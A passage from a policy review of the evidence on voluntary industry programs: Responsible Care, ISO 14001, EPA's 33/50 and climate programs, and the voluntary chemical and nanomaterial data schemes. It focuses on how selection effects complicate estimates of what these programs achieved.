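| The same, also correcting for firms' decisions to join | Between 2% lower and 12% higher |
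| Published version, with a larger sample and the same kind of correction | Intensity 15.1% higher |

The correction in the last two rows uses instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the pollution being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger draw their instruments from the circumstances of a firm's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do that work anyway, and when it joins, all of its plants become members. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change its plant in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, membership is the likely cause.

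Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of 200 similar plants have sister plants under heavy local pressure. In that half, 70% belong to Responsible Care members, compared with 30% in the other half. If pollution is 2% higher in the first half, the additional 40 percentage points of membership must explain it. Joining therefore raises pollution by about 5% (2% divided by 0.4). The calculation compares the two halves rather than members with non-members, so it does not matter that members were dirtier to begin with.

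The working paper uses several facts about a firm's other plants, including how much of their pollution falls under strict federal standards for hazardous air pollutants, how dirty their branches of the industry are, and who lives near them. Some firms have only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use whether the firm belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, whether it belonged in the previous year, and how many other plants in its branch belonged.

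These instruments are valid only if they affect a plant's pollution solely through membership. The Dow example would fail if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, or if it moved its dirtiest production there. The instruments for the full sample are easier to doubt. A firm that belonged to the association in 1988 may have had a lasting trait, such as old equipment or cautious management, that affected both its membership and its pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests that found no conflict among the instruments, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

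Correcting for selection removed most of the 24% difference, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. Firms that had more trouble cutting pollution seem to have been more likely to join. In some versions of the analysis, members' intensity was 7% to 9% higher than that of equivalent non-members in certain years.

The final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and are less favorable to the program. Plants whose owners joined emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back by roughly four years of average progress. Neither the working paper nor the published paper found that joining reduced pollution on average, but the first found no clear effect and the second a sizable increase, which suggests that the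 size of the estimate depends on the sample and method details.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also examine whether the program helped particular kinds of plant. Dirtier plants did somewhat better under it than cleaner ones, but it significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1% of participating plants. They then estimate what would have happened if all 884 plants outside the program in 1999 had joined and responded as members did: 377 would have become significantly more polluting and 17 significantly less. Under these conditions, expanding the program to the remaining firms would have made the air dirtier.

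It is unclear why joining would increase pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that firms treated membership as a substitute for cleaning up, but they did not test either explanation. Like King and Lenox, they note that their method would understate the program's benefits if it led non-members to improve.

### Accidents and reputation

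Responsible Care began as a response to an accident, and its codes covered more than toxic emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention that managers may have prioritized the code on process safety, which aims to prevent accidents, over the one on pollution.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), studied accidents separately in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. As an instrument for joining the program, they used the pressure firms faced from pollution rules, which could push a firm to join but should not affect whether one of its plants had an accident. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list this work among the studies in which self-regulation improved performance. The instrument is questionable, because a plant that installs new equipment to meet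 pollution rules may also become safer or more dangerous. Still, the result is a reason not to call the whole program a failure because of the emissions data.

The program also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the program existed. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees a problem without changing the problem. Members' emissions did not justify the improvement in reputation, though fewer accidents would have justified some of it.

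### Programs that expelled members

King and Lenox concluded that a code without penalties will attract firms that want to shield themselves from scrutiny. There is some support for this in Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade-association programs, which used data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox, the programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, while the less successful programs did not.

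The threat of expulsion may have kept out firms that wanted membership only as cover, but Lenox calls this explanation speculation, and four programs are too few to test it. The programs served different industries, and other differences between those industries may have affected who joined. The cause could also run the other way, since an association with mostly clean members may find it easier to expel the few that are not. Evidence that a program's membership changed after it began expelling firms would be more convincing.

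Expulsion rules can also improve the average record of a program's members without reducing pollution, because a dirty firm that stays away or has to leave still pollutes. The program then covers less of the risk, unless the threat of expulsion persuades some of these firms to improve and remain.

The ski industry's Sustainable Slopes program, like early Responsible Care, relied on participants to monitor themselves and certify their own compliance. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite a 2006 study by Rivera, de Leon and Koerber that found no link between participation and better environmental performance. They note that much of the evidence against voluntary programs comes from ones with self-monitoring, including the government's 33/50 program. This makes it hard to tell whether voluntary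 codes fail in general or only when no outsider checks compliance.

### ISO 14001 and outside auditors

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility reviews its environmental practices, makes a plan, assigns responsibility for carrying it out, and prepares to correct problems. Facilities may declare their own compliance, but ISO strongly encourages them to hire an outside auditor, and certified facilities need a new audit every year.

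*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) cites initial certification costs of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and an auditor may also uncover violations of the law. But any firm can join, even one with a poor record, and a facility can stay certified without showing that its compliance has improved. The standard appears to have no penalties for members that fall short.

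Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with those rules.

Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. The model's estimated chance of certification was 1.8% for a facility that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995 and 1996, and about 1% for one that had always complied or never complied. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a facility that always complied may already have a good reputation, while the worst offenders may not care about theirs or may find the standard too costly to meet. Frequent inspections and stricter state rules on hazardous air pollutants also made certification more likely.

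Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the others, a gap of about one percentage point. Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification itself reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Both figures can be right if the facilities that chose certification would otherwise have been out of compliance roughly 19% of the time, more often than the rest. A simple comparison of the two groups would then hide most of the program's benefit. The estimated benefit was somewhat smaller among facilities with perfect past records, which suggests that admitting firms with worse records was worthwhile.

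This result depends heavily on the correction for selection. Potoski and Prakash first model which facilities seek certification, then adjust the compliance estimate. They use a facility's past emissions as the instrument, assuming that these affect compliance only by changing the likelihood of certification. They support this assumption by arguing that air pollution rules mostly dictate equipment and record-keeping rather than how much a facility can emit. But a facility with higher emissions may have more equipment to maintain and more rules to follow. The result holds without the instrument, but the correction then depends on an assumption about the statistical distribution of unmeasured factors.

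There are other reasons for caution. The paper reports an average of 11.4% for the whole sample, which is inconsistent with an average of 12.5% for uncertified facilities, since they make up 96% of the sample. Some facilities may have earned certification late in 2001, after most of the period over which their compliance was measured. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that they lacked data on other voluntary programs the facilities had joined, and those programs may explain part of the difference in compliance.

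Better compliance does not necessarily mean less pollution, and studies disagree about ISO 14001's effect on emissions. Vidovic and colleagues' review cites a separate paper by Potoski and Prakash and one by Toffel, both of which found that certified facilities cut emissions more than others did. King, Lenox and Terlaak found that certification gave outsiders information about a firm's efforts to improve its management but was not associated with lower emissions. A standard that requires firms to track their legal duties may be better at preventing missed deadlines and faulty records than at reducing emissions.

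### Responsible Care with outside certification

Responsible Care later adopted a similar system, which let researchers study the effect of adding outside checks to an existing program. In 1996, the association introduced a voluntary peer review of members' management systems, but reviewers did not look for legal violations or measure emissions. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so much of the code no longer went beyond the law. That year, the association announced that it would make outside certification mandatory.

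The new system began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited auditors visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its facilities, and the company must renew its certification every three years. A company can choose a version that also earns it ISO 14001 certification. Members must report performance data for the association to publish on its website, according to Quality Digest, a trade magazine. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but, as under the old codes, the company does not have to reach a particular level of emissions.

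King believed the reforms had helped. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that after some resistance, the industry had responded to his research with Lenox by changing the program's leadership, adding outside verification and creating a way to discipline members. He cited newer research suggesting that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the amount of toxic chemicals they generated.

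Later evaluations do not confirm that certification reduced members' emissions. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members after 2005 with the change among other chemical plants over the same years. For example, if members' emissions fell by 10% and other plants' by 8%, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of 2 percentage points. This method accounts for members having had consistently higher emissions, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform.

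A preliminary 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues reported that members' emissions dropped relative to those of other plants but did not start to decline any faster after 2005. The final version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and corrects for firms' decisions to join. It found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

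Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. This is weaker evidence against certification, because serious accidents are rare and even a useful reduction could be hard to detect. Auditors may also have had less to improve if membership had already made plants safer in the 1990s.

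Neither result is strong evidence on whether certification changed who belonged to the program. In their 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues classified each plant as a member or non-member for the whole period, and counted firms as participants only if they had obtained certification. That makes it easier to isolate the effect on plants that stayed, but a company that quit to avoid an audit would not be recorded as a poor performer driven out by certification. Certification could have removed firms that had joined to deflect scrutiny and still shown no effect on the emissions of those that remained.

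The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. These figures cover only members. In the 1990s, members' pollution intensity fell by almost 12% a year, but the studies that corrected for selection found no benefit from joining.

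## What happened when governments invited firms to cut pollution?

A government can choose which companies to approach, whereas the organizers of Responsible Care worked with whichever companies belonged to their association. When EPA started its first voluntary program in 1991, it wrote first to the companies that released the largest amounts of toxic chemicals. Most of them joined, and releases fell quickly, but economists still disagree about whether the program caused the drop.

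### Letters to the largest polluters

EPA named the program 33/50 after its targets. It aimed to cut the total amount of 17 chemicals that American factories released, or sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The chemicals included benzene, lead, mercury and several common solvents.

A company joined by sending EPA a letter saying it was willing to make reductions, and it could choose its own target or set none. EPA did not penalize companies that refused, missed their targets or dropped out. Those that joined could expect publicity, certificates and technical advice. In July 1991, EPA (1991) announced that 236 of the first 600 companies had committed themselves, and it published their names.

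The letters went out in several waves. The program's final report (EPA, 1999) lists 509 companies in the "top 600", because mergers and corrections to the mailing list had reduced the number.

| When EPA wrote | Companies | Share that joined | Joiners' share of the group's 1988 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991, to the largest emitters | 509 | 64% | 81% |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 18% | 30% |
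| 1992 to 1994 | 2,512 | 6% | 31% |
| Never | 2,612 | 0.3% | 1% |
| All eligible companies | 10,167 | 13% | 62% |

Only about one company in eight joined, but those companies accounted for 62% of the releases. The 328 that joined from the top group made up 3% of all eligible companies and produced more than half of all releases. Counting members would have badly understated how much of the risk the program covered.

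EPA's choice of whom to ask first explains only part of this. Among the largest emitters, companies that joined had released an average of 2.5 million pounds in 1988, compared with 1.0 million for those that declined. Among the companies invited in July, joiners averaged about twice as much as the rest. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report that among publicly traded companies, joiners also released more per dollar of sales, so they were not simply bigger businesses.

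The table cannot show how much the letters mattered, because EPA followed up most persistently with the largest companies, which also had the most to gain from good publicity. Companies that received no letter almost never joined, but they were also small emitters.

Another weakness was that the targets weighted every pound equally, so a pound of toluene, a solvent, counted as much as a pound of mercury. Toluene made up a quarter of the 1988 total. A company could meet its target by using less toluene without reducing its most toxic releases.

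### The fall in releases

Releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals fell from 1.5 billion pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the program reached its final target a year early. EPA gave most of the credit to the companies that had joined.

Critics objected to measuring reductions from 1988. More than a quarter of the decline between 1988 and 1995 had already happened by 1990, before EPA sent any letters. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* reports that measuring from 1991 instead shrinks the reduction achieved by 1994 from 51% to 28%. It also cites a survey by INFORM, an environmental research group, in which 31% of participants had started their reductions before 1991. These companies could join and receive a certificate for work they had already begun.

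Binding rules also contributed to the cuts. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, led the United States to ban production of two of the program's chemicals from 1996. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of those two fell by 86%, releases of the other 15 fell by 40%, and releases of toxic chemicals outside the program fell by 25%. The ozone treaty cannot explain the 15-percentage-point gap between the last two figures, but companies also expected new air pollution standards for the chemicals on EPA's list, which may explain part of it.

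Companies that stayed out cut their releases too. EPA's totals, converted to yearly rates, allow a rough comparison:

| | 1988–1990, before the program | 1990–1995, during the program |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year |
| Companies that did not | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year |
| Gap | 7.2 points | 6.1 points |

During the 33/50 program, companies that joined cut pollution faster than other companies, by 6 percentage points a year. The gap had been slightly wider before the program began, so on these figures the whole difference could be a selection effect.

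The comparison would miss any effect on companies that received a letter but did not sign up. According to Mazurek, EPA believed there was such an effect. Both groups cut pollution faster after 1990, which fits that belief but also fits other explanations. For example, the Toxics Release Inventory had only recently made factories' emissions public, and companies near the top of the list had reason to act whether or not they signed up.

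Some companies joined and then did very little. EPA could check the pledges of 779 participants against their later releases, and 186 fell short. Those 186 had promised to cut their 1988 releases by about half, but their combined releases rose by 1% from 1990 to 1995.

### Why the studies disagree

The economist Madhu Khanna co-wrote two studies that found the program worked, while another economist, Neha Khanna, co-wrote one that found no clear benefit.

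The earliest of the three, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), examined the chemical industry and found that joining reduced releases. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports the size of that reduction as a little under 19%. Its own estimate, from 319 manufacturers in many industries, is that by 1995 the program had reduced joiners' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also found that participants made faster reductions.

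Vidovic and Khanna reached the opposite conclusion, as did an earlier paper by Gamper-Rabindran, *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006). Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted the rest by toxicity, and found no overall reduction in emissions from the program, though releases did fall in some industries.

The studies disagree partly because their samples differ, and in some samples the companies that stayed out cut their releases about as much as those that joined. Across all the companies in EPA's records, joiners cut their releases by 42% between 1991 and 1995, and others by 30%. Among the 368 publicly traded companies that Vidovic and Khanna studied, joiners cut theirs by 42% and others by 44%.

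Innes and Sam also studied publicly traded companies, but only manufacturers. Before the program, joiners in their sample had cut their releases by 18.5% and non-joiners by 35.5%, the reverse of the pattern in EPA's totals. Joiners' releases then fell by an average of about 50% between 1991 and 1995, so Innes and Sam's large estimate of the program's effect, 45%, implies that joiners would have made almost no progress on their own, at a time when companies outside the program cut their releases by a third. This is possible if the joiners in this sample had been laggards, but it would be hard to believe of joiners in general.

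The studies also define joining differently. EPA counted a company as a participant if any of its plants took part, but some plants sent in their own commitments. A preliminary version of *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) found that 1,268 participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had made a commitment. The committed plants reduced their releases by about 35 percentage points a year more than other plants. When Bi and Khanna counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, the estimate dropped to about 6 points.

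The two figures are consistent, since committed plants were 18% of the total and 18% of 35 is about 6. This suggests that plants without their own commitment did nothing extra, and that studies of whole companies diluted the effect by mixing the two kinds of plant. But 35 points a year is hard to believe. Over five years, it would cut a plant's releases to less than a fifth of what they would otherwise have been, and the raw differences between participants and other plants are far smaller.

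Vidovic and Khanna also studied individual plants, but only those whose parent companies had joined. They compared 126 plants that made their own commitments with 1,908 that did not. Because EPA publicized parent companies, a plant gained nothing extra by making its own commitment. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a commitment when no reward depends on it. It could miss a benefit that reached every plant in a company, since the parent companies of the 1,908 had also promised reductions.

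Vidovic and Khanna's results leave open the possibility that the program reduced releases. In two of the three main versions of the analysis, committed plants had releases about 40% lower than comparable plants, but the margin of error ran from roughly 75% lower to 30% higher. In the third version, the reduction was larger and statistically significant. With only 126 committed plants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. They also tried a sample of 8,583 plants that included companies outside the program, and again found no significant effect.

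They then applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data and found that participating plants had, if anything, increased their releases. So the disagreement is about more than which plants to count.

The choice of instruments may explain part of the difference. Vidovic and Khanna used how much a plant had already cut its releases between 1988 and 1990. Bi and Khanna tested the same measure and rejected it because it seemed to be linked to later releases other than through participation. They relied partly on whether a company was in one of the first two waves of letters, which has a similar problem. EPA chose the first wave for its high emissions, and a company with high emissions may have more cheap ways to reduce them.

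The research is therefore consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial one. The largest estimates are the least plausible, because they can be right only if the firms that joined would otherwise have done much worse than the firms that didn't.

### Fewer visits from inspectors

Innes and Sam also asked whether regulators went easier on companies that joined, despite EPA's promise of neutral enforcement.

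Companies that joined had more reason to want this. In 1989 and 1990, the average joiner had about 13 inspections under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, while the average non-joiner had fewer than 3. Regulators had taken enforcement action against 42% of joiners and 10% of the others. Much of the difference was due to size, because the average joiner had nearly seven times as many employees. Innes and Sam allowed for size and other differences and still found that a recent enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

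Regulators then treated the companies that joined more leniently. By 1995, participation had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the estimation method, and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. These estimates exclude any drop in inspections that a company earned by polluting less.

Vidovic and Khanna describe 33/50 as a program without incentives. If Innes and Sam are right, it is a poor example of one. Companies may have understood that there was an unofficial reward, even though EPA denied offering one.

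The timing of the pollution cuts raises doubt about what regulators got in return for lighter scrutiny. Innes and Sam found that between 70% and 85% of the program's effect on pollution came in 1992, its first full year, while the lighter scrutiny continued through 1995. Companies may have made a single large improvement and kept it up. Or they may have signed up in 1991 knowing that reductions were already on the way, in which case regulators gave them several years of fewer inspections for work they would have done anyway. The statistical correction for selection is supposed to rule out the second explanation, but it depends on how well the available data predict who joined.

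The same large manufacturers responded differently to programs that offered different rewards. Videras and Alberini found that 56% of the companies in their sample joined 33/50, but only 34% joined WasteWi$e, an EPA program to reduce office paper, packaging and other ordinary waste. Companies responsible for more contaminated sites were slightly less likely to join WasteWi$e, which dealt with lightly regulated materials. Makers of consumer goods, which could advertise membership to shoppers, were more likely to join.

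### Voluntary programs on climate

The United States had no law limiting greenhouse gases in the 1990s, so they were an obvious subject for voluntary programs. Evaluators often found that the firms that joined were already doing what they had signed up to do.

Green Lights, which EPA started in 1991, asked businesses and other organizations to install efficient lighting wherever it would pay for itself. Congress's auditors found that 593 of its 2,308 participants were companies that made, sold or installed lighting products, according to Mazurek. These companies would probably have fitted efficient lights in their own buildings without encouragement. They made up a quarter of the membership but only about 6% of the emission reductions that EPA claimed, so excluding them would lower the participation figures much more than the claimed reductions. A more serious problem for the program's claims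 is that 43% of U.S. commercial floor space already had energy-saving lighting features before Green Lights was under way.

Under the Climate Challenge program, electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found that utilities that joined early were more likely to cooperate in substance, while those that joined later tended to cooperate symbolically. The paper attributes the difference to the political and social pressures on each group. Late joiners could share the reputation others had built without doing the same work.

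Bi and Khanna's preliminary study found a similar pattern in 33/50. Plants that joined in 1991 made the largest reductions, and those that joined later did no better than plants outside the program. If the pattern is general, a program's early results will overstate how well it works later, and membership growth will overstate how much new members add. But the early joiners in 33/50 included most of the largest emitters, which EPA had pressed hardest, so that pressure may explain their larger reductions better than when they joined.

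Late joiners cannot account for Vidovic and Khanna's negative finding, because every company in their sample that took part had joined in 1991.

Climate Wise, another EPA program, helped manufacturers save energy and reduce emissions. Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011), in *The Performance of Industrial Sector Voluntary Climate Programs*, used confidential census records to compare its members with similar manufacturers. They measured spending on fuel and electricity, which is only a rough guide to a company's efforts to cut emissions because it also changes with prices and output. They concluded that any effect was no more than 10% and probably less than 5%, which might still be worthwhile if the program was cheap to run.

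The federal government also kept a voluntary registry in which companies could report reductions in greenhouse gases. A company could report on selected projects and leave out the rest of its operations. For example, a utility that closed one old boiler and expanded two coal plants could report the closure as a reduction.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, compared what electric utilities reported to a voluntary registry with their actual emissions, which could be calculated from other data. As a group, participating utilities reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions from non-participants fell. Participation had no significant effect on a utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Vidovic and Khanna cite this research as a reason for relying on the mandatory Toxics Release Inventory.

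The registry is the clearest example in this section of a program that gave companies credit without requiring better performance. Researchers could show this only because utilities' emissions were also recorded elsewhere, since in the registry's data alone the participants would have looked like the companies making progress.

### Screening at the door

EPA took another approach in 2000 with Performance Track, which accepted only sites with good records. EPA's *National Environmental Achievement Track Program Description* lists four conditions for entry: an environmental management system, past achievements along with a commitment to further improvement, a public outreach and reporting program, and a record of sustained compliance with the law.

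In return, EPA gave members national recognition and made them a low priority for inspection. EPA counted nearly 300 members in the program's early years.

Such screening makes it hard for a poor performer to use membership as cover. It also means that members will compare well with other sites whether or not the program achieves anything. A fair evaluation would have to look for benefits before sites join and among non-members. A site with a poor record might clean up in order to qualify, and inspectors who spend less time on reliable sites can spend more on the others. EPA closed Performance Track in 2009.

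Such rewards also have legal limits. Project XL, which EPA began in 1995, offered companies relief from particular rules if they could show they would do better than the rules required. Congress had not given EPA authority to waive the law, so participants risked lawsuits. Mazurek reports that most of the projects were largely possible under the existing rules. An agency can promise companies fewer inspections more easily than it can change what the law requires of them.

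Mexico's Clean Industry program attracted a different group. A plant that joined paid for an environmental audit, agreed to correct the problems the audit found, and received a certificate once it had corrected them. Vidovic and Khanna note that participants could in effect delay inspections and possible fines.

Blackman, Lahiri, Pizer and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries*, found that plants were more likely to join a voluntary program if regulators had recently fined them. The program therefore attracted plants with known problems, which Performance Track would have turned away. After certification, however, regulators did not fine these plants at a substantially lower rate than others. Fines are an imperfect measure of a plant's behavior, because they also depend on how often inspectors visit. A plant that went from many violations to an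 average number would also have improved, even if it was still fined as often as other plants.

Clean Industry and 33/50 both suggest that enforcement can push poor performers into a voluntary program. This works only while the regulator keeps inspecting and fining companies outside the program, since otherwise joining offers no relief from enforcement.

### Combining the evidence

*Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) pooled earlier studies of different programs and found that participants improved somewhat less, on average, than non-participants. The results were worst for programs in which participants monitored themselves.

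The average is hard to interpret because it combines programs that recruited heavy polluters with programs that drew companies already making progress. It also reflects the weaknesses of the original studies, some of which dealt with selection more carefully than others. For 33/50 alone, the result would depend on whether the pool included Innes and Sam's estimate or Vidovic and Khanna's. The finding about self-monitoring is more useful, though programs with outside audits may have differed in other ways.

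In their review *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Borck and Coglianese (2009) distinguished between how many firms join a program, how much joining changes each firm, and how far the program affects firms outside it. A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. The 33/50 program, for instance, covered most of the pollution it targeted, but its effect on each member is still disputed and its effect on other companies is largely unknown. Borck and Coglianese concluded that any benefits from voluntary programs are likely to be modest.

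A more recent review by Segerson (2018) focuses on the threat of regulation, which some scholars consider necessary for voluntary programs to work. The evidence from 33/50 is mixed. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join, and reduced their releases more, in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that could lobby for stricter laws. Vidovic and Khanna found that such pressures generally did a poor job of predicting which plants made commitments.

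A threat of regulation also makes a program harder to evaluate, because it gives companies outside the program a reason to cut pollution too.

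## What happened when regulators asked firms to volunteer safety data?

In the programs described so far, regulators asked companies to run cleaner plants. Regulators have also invited companies to share what they know about a product's dangers and sometimes to run new tests. These requests are closer to those made in AI testing programs, but they are harder to evaluate. Factories that did not join 33/50 still had to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, whereas a company that stays out of a data program may leave no data.

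### Sponsors for 2,800 chemicals

In late 1998, the EPA, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched the High Production Volume Challenge. The aim was to publish basic hazard data by 2005 on all of the nearly 2,800 chemicals that the United States produced or imported at a rate of at least a million pounds a year.

A company "sponsored" a chemical by promising to summarize existing studies and run new ones to fill any gaps in an internationally agreed set of screening tests, as EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships* explains. Each sponsor sent EPA a test plan, and outsiders had 120 days to comment on it. Companies could share the work, and at one point EPA counted 469 companies and 187 consortia among the sponsors.

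Participation was high. EPA eventually counted more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals, nearly four-fifths of the original list. Companies sponsored about 1,400 of them through the American program and the rest through international efforts.

Chemicals without a sponsor became known as orphans. In June 2004, Environmental Defense (2004) found 532 chemicals on the original list with no sponsor or exemption, and judged that between 156 and 259 of them were true orphans. Some of the 532 had never had a sponsor, and others had lost theirs when companies withdrew.

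Participation was much lower for chemicals that reached the million-pound threshold after the program began. By 2004, companies had sponsored only about 100 of the more than 700 such chemicals, according to Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). This may be because the launch drew attention to the chemicals on the original list, and nobody pressed the makers of the newer ones as hard. Similarly, in the 33/50 program, companies that received no letter almost never joined.

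### Compulsory tests for the orphans

EPA had said it would use its legal powers to get data on chemicals without sponsors, known as orphans. But the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, let it order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. EPA therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could demand more. The Environmental Defense Fund (formerly Environmental Defense) noted that EPA had dropped some orphans from its final test rules because it lacked evidence of exposure.

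The program was 13 years old by the time EPA reached the last 45 orphans. According to Denison and Tracy (2012), who worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, EPA proposed to order tests on the 23 for which it could show enough exposure. For the others, it proposed a rule requiring companies to notify the agency before putting the chemical to a significant new use. This rule would produce no data by itself, but it would stop companies from expanding the use of an untested chemical without EPA's knowledge.

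EPA could also require companies to report information they already had, which takes less justification than ordering tests. A federal committee that advises EPA on testing urged it to require such reports for 276 high-volume chemicals, according to Chemical Processing's *Voluntary action might head off additional regulatory measures*. The committee wanted unpublished safety studies and figures on production and exposure.

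There is no good evidence that the orphans were more dangerous than the sponsored chemicals. A company might have refused to sponsor a chemical because it expected bad results, or because it was about to stop production and didn't want to pay for tests. Production of some orphans did fall below the threshold. Results from the compulsory tests would not settle whether orphans were more dangerous, because EPA could order tests only on those with evidence of risk or exposure, which may differ from the rest.

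Sponsoring a chemical did not guarantee complete data on it. EPA's 2004 status report on the program has an appendix on overdue test plans, and in 2012 the Environmental Defense Fund was still asking for compulsory tests on sponsored chemicals with incomplete data. Even a complete set of results covered only a chemical's hazards. EPA also needed to know how much of the chemical people were exposed to before it could decide whether to restrict it, so the committee's request for exposure figures mattered.

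### Refusals after the first round

In December 2000, EPA announced a more demanding program, the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, to evaluate risks to children. It asked companies to sponsor 23 chemicals that researchers had found in human tissue and the environment, and 20 found sponsors. Sponsors first assembled the existing data on hazard and exposure. Outside experts then discussed which data were missing, and EPA could ask the sponsor to volunteer for another round of tests.

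In 2011, EPA's Inspector General, who audits the agency, concluded that the program had not achieved its goals. The Inspector General criticized how EPA had chosen the chemicals and told the public about the results, and also found that some companies had declined to collect and submit more information. EPA had decided not to use its legal powers to require it.

Companies sponsored 87% of the program's chemicals, so it would have looked like a success judged by participation alone. The later refusals are more interesting than the three chemicals without sponsors, because the companies that refused had by then seen the first round of data and knew what EPA wanted to ask next. Such private knowledge can cause adverse selection. But the companies may also have refused because of cost, and without the missing tests nobody can show that their chemicals were more dangerous than the others.

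### Eleven submissions in Britain

Nanoscale materials posed a different problem because regulators had no list of products to start from. These materials have structures about 1 to 100 nanometers across, while a human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nanometers wide, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. At the nanoscale, a familiar substance can become stronger or more reactive, and may become more toxic.

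Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a voluntary reporting scheme for engineered nanoscale materials in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. It wanted data on the materials' properties, hazards and exposure to decide what controls they needed. Interest was modest from the start. Defra sent its consultation on the scheme to more than 120 interested parties and received 37 replies (Defra, 2009).

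Defra contacted companies directly, but it had received only six submissions by April 2007 (Bergeson, 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). That autumn the total was nine, seven from industry and two from academia. A government advisory committee recommended clearer guidance to attract more participants (Bergeson, 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The total was still nine the following May and eventually reached 11.

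Defra then paid for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies in the field (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The survey suggests that officials did not know enough about the industry to say which companies had failed to report. Eleven submissions might have been a tenth of the eligible total or half of it. Officials also could not tell whether the missing companies had something to hide, found the forms too burdensome, or did not think of their products as nanomaterials.

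### The American nanomaterials program

EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008, when Defra's scheme had been running for more than a year. The program had two tiers. In the basic tier, companies reported what they already knew about a material's properties, hazards, uses and exposure, and how they managed the risks. In the in-depth tier, they helped plan and pay for new tests on representative materials.

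EPA promoted the program heavily. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations individually and presented the program at more than 30 meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) gives several measures of the response:

| Measure | Result by late 2008 |
|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations in the basic tier | 29, with 7 more promising to submit data |
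| Nanoscale materials reported | 123 |
| Chemicals probably on sale in nanoscale form | 91, of which participants reported 28 |
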